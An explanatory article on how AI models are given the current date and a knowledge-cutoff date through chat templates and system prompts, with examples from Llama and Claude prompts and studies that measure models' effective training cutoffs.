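# Current-date and knowledge-cutoff statements in AI model prompts

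## How a model is told the date

A current-date statement is a short text, usually one line, that gives today's date to a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It often appears next to a line giving the date when the model's training data end. The company or developer running the model normally puts both lines in the text the model receives before the user's first message. A language model has no clock, so without this statement or other dated text in its input, it can only guess the date from what it learned in training.

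The guess matters because many answers depend on the current date, such as who holds an office, how old somebody is, whether a deadline has passed, and which version of a program is newest.

### Weights, tokens and prompts

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected calculating units. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The resulting base model continues a given text fluently but is not very good at answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which for an assistant are mostly conversations. Using the model after release does not change its weights.

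Models take in and produce text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude averages about 3.5 English characters. Models split dates differently. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2", while a 2025 model from the French company Mistral receives dates digit by digit.

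The context is all the text a model can draw on while it produces its next token. Anthropic compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data. Many recent models write out visible intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. These steps become part of the context, so a year that a model settles on in its reasoning can carry over into the answer.

In an assistant, the context usually opens with a system prompt, the text that the company or developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as an example of what this text supplies to Claude at the start of every conversation in its web and mobile apps. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies have to become one long sequence of tokens, and a chat template does that job. It is a piece of code, shipped with the model, that joins the messages together and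 inserts markers to show where each begins and whose it is. The template may also insert the date. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a model trained for chat still does nothing except continue a sequence of tokens. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them.)

In this report, the "date line" is the wording in a prompt that states the current date, and the "cutoff line" is the wording that states when the model's training data end.

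### Why the weights cannot contain today's date

When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights as a file, and copies of that file run on many machines for months or years. A request in March and a request in November use the same weights. If someone asks "What is today's date?" on both days, with no other text in the context and the software set to pick the most likely token every time, the model will give the same answer twice, and at least one answer will be wrong. Hardware rounding can make outputs vary slightly between runs, but that variation is unrelated to the date.

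If a developer trained the sentence "Today is 5 December 2026" into a model's weights, it would be true for only one day. More frequent training shortens the delay but doesn't remove it, because each round produces another fixed file that immediately starts to go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions continual fine-tuning and access to external databases of recent facts as ways to keep a released model current. Unlike fine-tuning, the databases leave the weights unchanged, because their contents enter the context when the model is used.

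A model's weights can hold many dated facts and a tendency to name a particular year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model learns which year to state during supervised fine-tuning, and that a line in the prompt easily replaces it.

Information about when events happened is not enough to determine the current date. "The Paris Olympics opened on 26 July 2024" is correct whenever a model outputs it, but "The Paris Olympics took place last year" is correct only in 2025, and more information about the Olympics would not establish whether it is 2025.

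The philosopher John Perry illustrated this distinction in 1979, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, with a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting. The professor correctly believes that the meeting starts at noon, but at noon he is sitting motionless in his office. He gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. Perry called beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs". He also imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could agree on which of its sentences are true and still disagree about where they are standing.

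A model cannot be running before the latest events in its training data. The data don't indicate how long after those events it is running, because the weights are the same on the day of release as they are three years later.

### One request, step by step

Llama 3.2, a family of models that Meta released in 2024 with downloadable weights, is a convenient example because its template is public. Suppose a user opens an app built on it and types "What is the capital of France?", the question in Meta's sample prompt for the closely related Llama 3.1.

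1. The app puts the question into a list of messages, each with a label for its role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model. It hands the list to the template.
2. The template opens the system prompt with the cutoff line, "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023". These words are a constant. In a copy of the template on Hugging Face they stand in the code as fixed text, and the words "Today Date: " follow, with a variable after them.
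3. To fill that variable, the template reads the clock of the machine on which it is running. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* lists the function for this, `strftime_now`, which returns the current date and time in whatever format the template's author chose.
4. The template adds the developer's instructions, if there are any, then the user's question, and last a marker that opens the assistant's turn.
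5. The software converts the whole text into tokens, and the model continues it. The continuation is the reply.

The user sees none of the added text. On 10 February 2025 the system prompt would contain these two lines:

> Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
> Today Date: 10 Feb 2025

Two days later the same question, sent by the same app with the same settings, would arrive under these:

> Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
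> Today Date: 12 Feb 2025

Llama uses one token for the day, one for the month and two for the year, so the two inputs differ in exactly one token.

Changing one token in the date can change a model's answer. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 the same multiple-choice algebra question under two dates, 10 February and 12 February. The question asked for the zeros of x² + 1 in ℤ₂, a number system that contains only 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. Under 10 February, the model calculated 1² + 1 as 2 and wrongly concluded that there were no zeros. Under 12 February, it got 0 and gave the right answer, x = 1. The researchers held everything else fixed and always took the most likely token, so the date alone caused the difference. The date can affect a question that has nothing to do with time because the tokens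 of the date line feed into the calculation of every later token, as the rest of the prompt does.

A model cannot independently check the date in its prompt. The input looks the same whether the date came from an accurate clock, a misconfigured clock or a developer who typed it by hand. Even an accurate clock can give the wrong date for a user in another time zone. The docs.rs documentation for *hf chat template*, a separate implementation of the same template system, notes that the standard function uses the machine's local time zone. If a server keeps Los Angeles time, a user in Auckland will get yesterday's date for most of the day.

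Llama is typical in these respects. Zahran and colleagues examined the templates of six models from five vendors. All six print a cutoff immediately before the date, each in its own wording, and five take the date from the clock.

### Other ways for a date to arrive

Sometimes the user supplies the date, either outright ("it's 3 March and my tax return is late") or by mentioning something recent.

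Documents in the context can also indicate the date. Many assistants search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the context, and a news story dated 4 December is good evidence that today is no earlier than 4 December. A model that works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions on a computer, also encounters file modification times, log entries and email headers. These are all only clues to the current date, since the newest file in a folder may be an hour old or six years old.

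A clock tool is more exact. Tools are functions that a developer makes available to a model. Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives the code for an example called `current_time`, which reads the machine's clock and returns the time as text. The developer's software lists the function in the prompt, and if the model needs the time, it outputs a request in an agreed format. The model cannot run the function itself, so the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and has the model continue. Meta's *Llama 3.2* page describes a separate role for these result messages, alongside the system, user and assistant roles.

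Even a clock reading reaches the model as tokens. It is fresher than a date line because the software reads the clock at the moment of the request and can read it again an hour or a week later. But the model has to call a tool to get the reading, and a model whose training left it with a strong default year may answer without doing so.

### Missing, outdated and disputed dates

The date line usually works without anyone noticing it. Problems occur when the line is missing or outdated, or when the model's output contradicts it.

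Developers can omit the date unintentionally. Anthropic's system prompts for its apps do not apply to its API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude, so developers who want a date there must add it themselves. Among open models, the templates for Mistral and IBM's Granite include the date in a default system prompt. Zahran and colleagues note that a developer's own system prompt replaces the default, removing the date.

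Outdated dates also come from defaults. Llama 3.1's template prints 26 July 2024 unless the surrounding software passes in a date. Llama 3.2's template falls back on the same date under older releases of Transformers that lack the function for reading the clock. Zahran and colleagues found 26 July 2024 in the saved prompts of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, for a run on 27 September. A date that is correct when the template writes it can also become outdated if the conversation stays open for days and nothing refreshes it.

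A stranger problem arises when the prompt gives a date and the model's output rejects it. When Zahran and colleagues set Llama 3.2's date line to 1 July 1963, the reply to one prompt began by objecting that this was not a valid date and came "before the birth of the computer". Computers existed before 1963, but the objection is fair because no language model was running then, and the line above gave a cutoff of December 2023. Rejecting a true date is harder to excuse. If a model's training data end in 2023 and its date line is from late 2026, its weights contain nothing about the nearly three years in between, and the correct date may look like a mistake or part of a story.

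## The wording of date and cutoff statements

Companies word the date and cutoff statements differently. Meta's prompt for its Llama models gives only the date and the cutoff, on consecutive lines. Anthropic's prompt for Claude adds several sentences on how to talk to someone who is writing after the training data ends, and a few facts that the model might otherwise get wrong.

Anyone can read the wording in an open model's chat template, because the template comes with the weights. The wording in a closed model's prompt becomes public only when the company publishes it or a user gets the model to repeat it.

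### Open models

The table gives Zahran and colleagues' list of what the templates of six open models print. OpenAI makes gpt-oss, and Hugging Face makes SmolLM3. The dates in the third column are samples.

| Model | Cutoff line | Date as printed | Where the date comes from | If the developer writes a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 | 14 Jul 2026 | Clock | Date stays |
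| Llama 3.1 | Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023 | 14 Jul 2026 | Fixed default, unless the software passes in a date | Date stays |
| Mistral Small | "… updated on 2023-10-01" | 2026-06-17 | Clock | Date disappears |
| gpt-oss | Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06 | 2026-06-17 | Clock | Date stays |
| Granite 3.3 | Knowledge Cutoff Date: April 2024 | July 14, 2026 | Clock | Date disappears |
| SmolLM3 | Knowledge Cutoff Date: June 2025 | 14 June 2026 | Clock | Date stays, unless the prompt contains "/system_override" |

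The five companies use four labels for the cutoff, because IBM and Hugging Face share one. All of them either spell out the month or put the year first, which avoids dates like 03/04/2026 that an American reads as March and a European as April. None of the six formats includes the day of the week or the time.

The last column matters most to developers. Suppose a shop gives its customer-service assistant the system prompt "You help customers return items within 30 days of purchase." Gpt-oss and Llama 3.2 keep the date line, so the model can work out whether a purchase on 20 October is still within the limit. If the shop uses Granite or Mistral Small, its prompt replaces the date line and the model has to guess, which the shop may not notice.

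The cutoff is fixed in all six templates, so the gap between it and the current date grows every day. On 14 July 2026, the gap was two years and seven months for Llama and thirteen months for SmolLM3. If a developer fine-tunes Llama on texts from 2026, the template will still give the cutoff as December 2023 until someone edits it.

### Claude's prompts since 2024

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that the first batch covered three models and was dated 12 July 2024. Anthropic's documentation site is available in several languages, but the prompts on it are in English.

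Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) gives the prompt for Claude 3 Haiku as a single paragraph. The prompt's second sentence is "The current date is {{currentDateTime}}." Anthropic's software replaces the placeholder in double braces with the actual date. The next sentence begins "Claude's knowledge base was last updated in August 2023" and then tells Claude to answer questions about events before and after that month as "a highly informed individual from August 2023" would when talking to someone from the current date. Versions of this instruction were still in Claude's prompts in November 2026.

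The larger Claude 3 Opus had nearly the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024) also allows Claude to tell the user that it is answering this way when relevant. Anthropic kept the August 2023 wording when it revised that prompt on 29 May 2026, by which time the imagined speaker was two years and nine months behind the listener.

For some time the date stayed in its own sentence near the top of the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (August 2025) puts it there, as does Anthropic's October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5.

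By February 2026 both lines had changed. The prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) has no separate date line, and the date placeholder appears only in a section on the knowledge cutoff, near the end. The phrase "reliable knowledge cutoff date" replaces "Knowledge base was last updated". Anthropic explains it as the date past which Claude "cannot answer questions reliably".

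The new term, "reliable cutoff", is better than "last updated", which suggests a database refreshed from time to time, so a user could reasonably expect another update soon. Mistral's "updated on" has the same drawback. "Reliable cutoff" refers to how far users can trust the answers, which allows Anthropic to name a month before the training data end. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Opus 4.6's data, while the prompt gives May 2025. For the next model, Opus 4.7, both give January 2026. Fable 5.1, a more capable model from September 2026, has June 2026 for both, as Willison noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026).

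The gap between a model's reliable cutoff and its first published prompt has also narrowed, from eight months for Opus 4.6 to two and a half for Opus 4.7 and two for Fable 5.1. The cutoff then falls further behind the current date for as long as the model stays in use. When Anthropic issued a new prompt for Opus 4.6 on 9 November 2026, the model's cutoff was still the end of May 2025, more than seventeen months earlier.

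The rules around the two lines also grew. The Haiku prompt covered date and cutoff in two sentences. The Opus 4.6 section of February 2026 took nine, before a block of facts about an election, and by November Anthropic had cut the nine to seven shorter ones. They tell Claude to do the following:

- give its latest information about matters such as who holds an office, with a warning that it may be outdated
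- admit when it cannot know about something that may have happened after the cutoff
- suggest web search
- bring up the cutoff only when it is relevant

In the section on time in *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), Anthropic also tells Claude to admit when it can't verify a web address, figure or name, and not to use a name it has inferred from somebody's email address. Anthropic seems to treat outdated and invented facts as related problems, since it asks Claude to be open about its uncertainty in both cases.

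### A speaker in the past who knows the listener's date

The "informed individual" instruction in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) describes a conversation between two people at different times. The speaker is in January 2026, and the listener is at whatever date the software fills in, such as 9 November 2026. The speaker is well informed up to January and knows nothing after that except the listener's date.

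The speaker takes facts from the cutoff month, January, but uses the listener's date for arithmetic. If the listener asks who is prime minister of some country, the speaker names whoever held the office in January and adds that this may be nine months out of date. If the listener asks how old somebody born in March 1990 is, the speaker counts to the listener's date and answers 36, although the right answer in January was 35.

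Claude needs both lines to do this. If the prompt gave only the date, Claude could do the arithmetic but might present January's prime minister as the current one. Claude could warn that its information ended in January if it had only the cutoff, but it could not tell how old that information was.

A model can sometimes infer that an event has happened without knowing its result. The men's football World Cup was scheduled for June and July 2026. A well-informed person whose knowledge ended in January 2026, if told it was now November, would assume that the tournament was over but would not know who had won. Anthropic's rule for events after the cutoff is that Claude "often can't know either way" and should admit it. That is the right answer to a question about the winner but a poor one to a question about whether the tournament has finished. Anthropic relies on the model to distinguish between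 them.

Another rule differs from the imagined conversation. A person in January would normally believe a friend from November who mentioned that the mayor had resigned in June. Anthropic tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny such claims when it can't check them. The February 2026 version of the Opus 4.6 prompt explains that Claude can't verify them while the search tool is off. The rule makes it harder for a user to plant false news, but it also means many users who are telling the truth get a stiff reply. Claude can still help with the task, for example by drafting a letter to the new mayor.

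"Highly informed" also overstates a model's knowledge of the months just before its cutoff. A person who follows the news in May 2025 knows that month's events especially well, but a model's training data usually covers its last months less fully than earlier ones, because people keep writing about events long after they happen and those later texts are missing. Choosing a reliable cutoff before the end of the data, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, makes the description more accurate.

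The instruction also gives the date indirectly. In the published prompts for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1, today's date appears only as the date of an imaginary listener. The model has to infer that the listener stands for the actual user, and therefore that the listener's date is today's. The resulting belief about today's date is what Perry called a locating belief. Prompts for older models, such as Claude 3 Opus, give the date directly with the words "The current date is".

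### Facts written into the prompt

Anthropic's index page for its prompts once gave the current date as the example of the up-to-date information they supply. A later version gives the company's current models and products instead. This small edit fits a change in the prompts, which now contain many facts as well as a date.

The best-known statement is about the US presidency. The Opus 4.6 prompt has a short block on the November 2024 election that Claude may use if a user asks. According to the block, Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris, took office on 20 January 2025 and is "the current president of the United States".

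All of this happened before the model's reliable cutoff of May 2025, so missing training data can't be the whole reason for the block. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) wrote that without the block the model would deny that Trump was president, because of the cutoff date together with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Willison does not describe a test, and Anthropic's prompt gives no reason, but the explanation is plausible because by August 2025 people had been writing about the 2020 election for nearly five years, while Trump had been back in office for only seven months.

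Anthropic dropped the block from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April 2026. Willison linked this to the model's new reliable cutoff of January 2026, eight months later than the old one. Opus 4.6's weights have not changed since its release, and its prompt still contained the block in November. Unlike a date taken from a clock, the block's reference to the "current" president does not update automatically, so Anthropic will have to edit it when the president changes.

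In Claude's prompts, Anthropic tells it to direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA, an older organisation, because NEDA's line "has been permanently disconnected". Here too, a model could be wrong about a change that its training data cover if most of the texts it learned from recommend the old helpline.

Other facts are later than the cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the reliable cutoff and includes a notice about events in June and July. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, suspended access to them on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the Department of Commerce lifted the controls. The notice was in use by 9 August, when Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog.

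Without the notice, Claude might have told a user who asked about the suspension that it could neither confirm nor deny it, an awkward answer about Anthropic's own products. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the events and explains that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". It adds that things may have changed since, so Claude should look for newer information when it can search. The notice is more careful than the block about the president because it includes a date for each event, the source of the information and a caveat that it may be outdated.

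Another passage in the same prompt is worded less carefully. It says Anthropic's software may redirect some questions from Fable models to Opus 5, and that users may find this confusing because "it's very recent!" Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a mechanism of this kind in June, and the remark was still in the prompt on 9 November.

Anthropic also has to keep the list of its models up to date. The November prompt for Opus 4.6 lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the newest, though neither existed at Opus 4.6's stated cutoff of May 2025. The prompt also includes a warning that earlier messages may correctly give a different cutoff, because users can switch models mid-conversation. If a user switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.6, for example, the context may contain a reply from "Claude" with a cutoff of June 2026, while the system prompt gives May 2025. Without the warning, Opus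 4.6 might treat the earlier reply as a mistake. This warning was the only sentence that Anthropic added to the Claude 3 Opus prompt in May 2026.

### Search instructions and unpublished text

For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on. The published rules therefore suit a Claude that cannot look anything up, which is why they so often end in advice to enable web search.

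The published prompts have moved towards having Claude look things up first. The Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April 2026, in Anthropic's archive, tells Claude to use an available tool to find missing information before asking the user for it. The November version goes further by stating that some tools, including ones for real-time data, stay hidden until Claude searches for them. It tells Claude to do that search before telling anyone that information is unavailable.

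For chats with search turned on, outsiders depend on text that users have extracted from the apps. The unofficial *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* compares a Sonnet 4.6 prompt from March 2026 with an Opus 4.7 prompt from April. The later prompt opens its rules on behaviour with a new section called "search_first". Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7, dated a day earlier, opens those rules with product information instead. Both texts could be accurate if the extracted one came from a chat with search turned on.

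The extracted prompts also include a plain date line with the day of the week. The March prompt has "The current date is Friday, March 20, 2026" directly after its opening sentence. If the extraction is accurate, Claude was still given the date directly that spring, at least in some chats, and did not have to infer it from the description of an imaginary listener.

The position of the date affects the cost of running a model. A company can save computation by caching, which means storing the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them for every request that begins the same way. The reuse has to stop at the first token that differs, because each token affects the calculations for the ones after it. Willison found the date placeholder only once in the published Fable 5.1 prompt, a few lines from the end, and remarked that this made sense for caching. With the date there, almost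 the whole prompt can stay in the cache from one day to the next. The extracted prompts from the spring had the date at the top, where a change invalidates nearly all the stored calculations. This may not have added much expense, because a date without a time changes only once a day.

Extracted text is weaker evidence than published text, because a model asked to repeat its prompt may paraphrase or invent. But published text can be incomplete. Willison pointed out that Anthropic leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools and doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its products for programming and office work. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt did not mention, the reply described further blocks of instructions after the core prompt, depending on which features were on. This is only the model's own account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's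 statement that other versions exist.

### Apps and the API

Anthropic's app prompts do not apply to the Claude API, so Opus 4.6 does not receive the app's date, its cutoff, the "informed individual" instruction or the block about the president when a developer sends it a question through the API. If Willison is right about why that block existed, a program built on Opus 4.6 could deny that Trump is president while the Claude app, running the same model, answered correctly.

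Developers can copy Anthropic's published wording into their own system prompts, but they have to fill in the current date from a clock and the correct cutoff for their model. When they move to a newer model, they also have to update the cutoff, since the old one would be too early.

Developers who run an open model on their own machines can see exactly what the model receives. Hugging Face's function for applying a template returns the finished prompt, which includes the day's date if the template reads the clock. Developers can also pass in a different date.

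When a company hosts the model, its servers may apply the template, and the developer does not see the result. Zahran and colleagues encountered this problem when they examined eleven programs and leaderboards for testing models. Some of these send their questions to a provider's servers, which may add a date that the tester cannot control and that does not appear in the tester's records. One of them, OpenAI's simple-evals, always writes the date 1 April 2024 into two of its own prompts. If the provider also adds the current date, the model receives two different dates, and the saved conversation shows only the old one.

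## What a knowledge cutoff is and how far it can be trusted

The month in a cutoff line can refer to any of three dates. The reported cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The reliable cutoff is the date up to which the developer says users can depend on the model's knowledge. The effective cutoff is the date that the model's knowledge of a particular source or subject actually reflects, and only testing can reveal it.

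In September 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* still listed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, with a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and training data that ran to July 2025. If a user asks Haiku 4.5 about an event in May 2025, the training data may well cover it, but Anthropic does not claim that the model's knowledge of that month is reliable.

Neither table gives an effective cutoff, because a model has a separate one for every subject. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which defined the term, gives the example of somebody who takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of tax law dates from 2022.

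Developers sometimes mix up their own dates. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the *Models overview* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data and August 2025 as the reliable cutoff, but Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of the training data.

Even when a developer gives the same month for the training data cutoff and the reliable cutoff, some of the data can be newer. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 as both cutoffs for a model released on 24 July, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model mentions data collected up to July 2026. Some of this material may have been published long before it was collected, since Anthropic also acquires printed texts. However, its web crawler was also running until July, and pages fetched that month could describe that month's events. The bulk of the data probably ends in May.

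### Why one date misdescribes a model

A developer assembles training data from many sources, each with its own end date. The summary for Opus 5 lists public web archives, licensed collections, Anthropic's own crawls, printed texts, conversations from users who allow it, and text written by other models. If the copy of an encyclopaedia dates from January and a news collection ends in May, the model has at least two cutoffs.

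Old text also outnumbers new text, because outdated pages stay online and other sites keep republishing them. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered because later writing about them is still missing. If every event produced 100 web pages in its first month and ten more each month after, a crawl at the end of June 2026 would contain 210 pages about an event from July 2025 but only 100 about one from June 2026. Those 100 pages would also be the earliest accounts, containing provisional death tolls and projected election results but not the court verdicts, official reports and encyclopaedia articles that come later. The early reliable cutoff for Haiku 4.5 allows for this thin coverage, but the two cutoff dates for Opus 5 are the same, which leaves no margin.

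Later training stages complicate the cutoff further because developers often use newer text for them. van Adrichem and colleagues found that the second stage of OLMo 2's pre-training, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text, moved the year implied by the model's verbs forward by two years. Fine-tuning can add even more recent material, including people's ratings of the model's answers.

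### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

Cheng and colleagues looked for effective cutoffs by testing which version of a document a model predicts best. Their measure was perplexity, which indicates how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

> perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A model that has seen a passage many times gives its tokens high probabilities, so the perplexity is low.

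The procedure for Wikipedia had five steps:

1. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They ran the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and calculated the perplexity. The model did not have to answer any questions.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest. This removed oddities such as an article that had turned into a redirect page for a month.
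4. They rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, so that they could compare the curves of different models.
5. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Some curves had a wide trough instead of a sharp low point, so they advised reading the result as a spread of dates.

The method worked well on three families of models trained only on the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama, a newer open model, best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

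To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for text resembling Wikipedia articles. More than 80% of the matching text in RedPajama's data came from article versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collections contain versions going back to 2016. The developers of another model, Falcon-RW, had excluded wikipedia.org, but their data still contained Wikipedia articles copied onto other sites.

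Developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters miss a lot of it. Falcon-RW's data still contained two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. RedPajama's web data contained one version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times.

In the Pile models, the effective cutoff depended on the number of Wikipedia copies in the training data as well as the date of the newest copy. The Pile's makers had deliberately included their 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested versions of the Pythia models trained without the duplicates, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

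These results are from 2024 and mostly concern models that are now obsolete. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to newer models in 2026, the gaps were even larger. OLMo 2 7B best predicted the September 2018 version of Wikipedia, and Llama 3.1 8B the May 2019 version, although the training data for both end in December 2023. Across 13 models, the method's estimate of when the training data ended was off by 2.71 years on average, while an estimate based on verb tense was off by less than a year.

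That makes perplexity a poor way to find the end of the training data, but Cheng and colleagues defined the effective cutoff as the version of a source that a model matches best. By that definition, 2018 may well be the right cutoff for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia. The measure doesn't show how much newer information the model has, since a model can predict old wording best and still answer questions about 2023. It also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a supplied text, so it works mainly on open models.

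### Dating a model by its answers

Questions about dated events work on closed models too. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted, such as the shooting of a particular executive outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Another model compared each answer with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 2. The study then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

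Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. The last break came before the published month for 17 of these, in the same month for three, and later for three. Most of the gaps were one to seven months, which the thin coverage of the last months could explain. Some were longer. The score for gpt-oss-120b, for example, fell in September 2023, ten months before the date that Pęzik and colleagues give as OpenAI's published cutoff.

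Many models had more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to different training stages. But 18 of the 35 models, from ten developers, had a break in January or February 2023, and ten developers are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same two months. A change in question difficulty, or in the web data the developers share, seems a better explanation.

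The subject of the questions matters as well. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated US facts: monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve. For most of these, the model had to choose between four similar values. When calculating accuracy, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above

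> T = C + ½ (B − C)

where C is the accuracy of random guessing, about 0.27, and B is the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. A model with 67% accuracy in those years would have a threshold of 47%.

On the test of exact monthly figures, Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ends in the second quarter of 2021. On the news questions, its last break is in September 2023, and Meta's published cutoff is December 2023. Both tests could be right despite the gap of more than two years. Exact monthly figures appear on far fewer pages than major news stories, so a model may stop retaining them earlier.

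Question tests have weaknesses too. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and GPT-4o refused 99% of the news questions after its last break. A refusal looks the same whether the model lacks the information or has learned to withhold it. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, points out that a plain question can also understate a model's knowledge, because the model may know a new fact but give the old one by default.

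### Stated cutoffs and forecasting tests

A user who trusts a stated cutoff that is later than the real one gets outdated answers. Researchers who test whether models can forecast events worry about the opposite error, that the training data includes events after the stated cutoff. Waiting for new events takes months, so these researchers often use backtesting, which means asking about events after the cutoff whose outcomes are already public. Backtesting fails if the model draws on training data that reveals the outcome.

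*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that stated cutoffs are too weak a safeguard. Developers publish them to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and don't guarantee that the training data contain nothing later. The date may refer only to pre-training, and later stages may use more recent data, such as users' preferences between answers. Some developers, including Mistral for some of its models, publish no date.

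Their main example is a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly replied that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. That date became public only on 8 November. The researchers concede that this isn't proof, because newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

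The news questions provide better evidence. OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo is September 2021. The model's score fell that month, but Pęzik and colleagues found a second break in April 2022, which suggests that the model had partial knowledge of the seven months in between. Qian and colleagues tested models on financial figures instead, and found that none of the three with a published cutoff had a measured boundary later than its cutoff. But their threshold would miss a model that knew only a few later facts, and a few are enough to spoil a forecasting test that asks about them.

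Facts from after the cutoff can also reach a model through the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported prompt for the Claude app that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and that year's restrictions on semiconductor exports, although the model's cutoff at the time was November 2024. A forecasting test run through the app would have given the model these facts along with every question.

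Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. Using the release date is safer, and it excludes fewer events than it used to because the gap between cutoff and release has narrowed. A three-month margin after Opus 5's cutoff would end after its release. Neither approach covers an app whose prompt the company keeps editing, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.6's prompt.

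### How a model can report its own cutoff

It may seem simplest to ask the model. A model can arrive at an answer in three ways, which can lead to different dates.

A model asked for its cutoff can repeat the date in its prompt. Its answer is then only as accurate as that date and doesn't show what the model retained from training. Llama 3.1's template gives December 2023, and both Llama 3.1 models tested by Pęzik and colleagues gave that month as their cutoff. But on the news questions, the smaller model's score fell for news from March 2023, and the larger model's fell for news from September 2023.

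Without a cutoff line in its prompt, a model can repeat a cutoff date it learned in training. A developer might fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant gives its cutoff, and the date will be wrong if those conversations were prepared for an earlier model. The model can also learn a wrong date from statements by other companies' models. Gpt-oss gave its cutoff as September 2021, about two years before its score on the news questions fell. That is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, whose replies have been copied widely online. OpenChat 3.5 also gave September 2021, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash in one of two answers. Copied ChatGPT replies are a likely source, though nobody has traced the answers to particular training texts. Gpt-oss's template gives June 2024, so either the test prompts lacked that line or the model's answer contradicted it.

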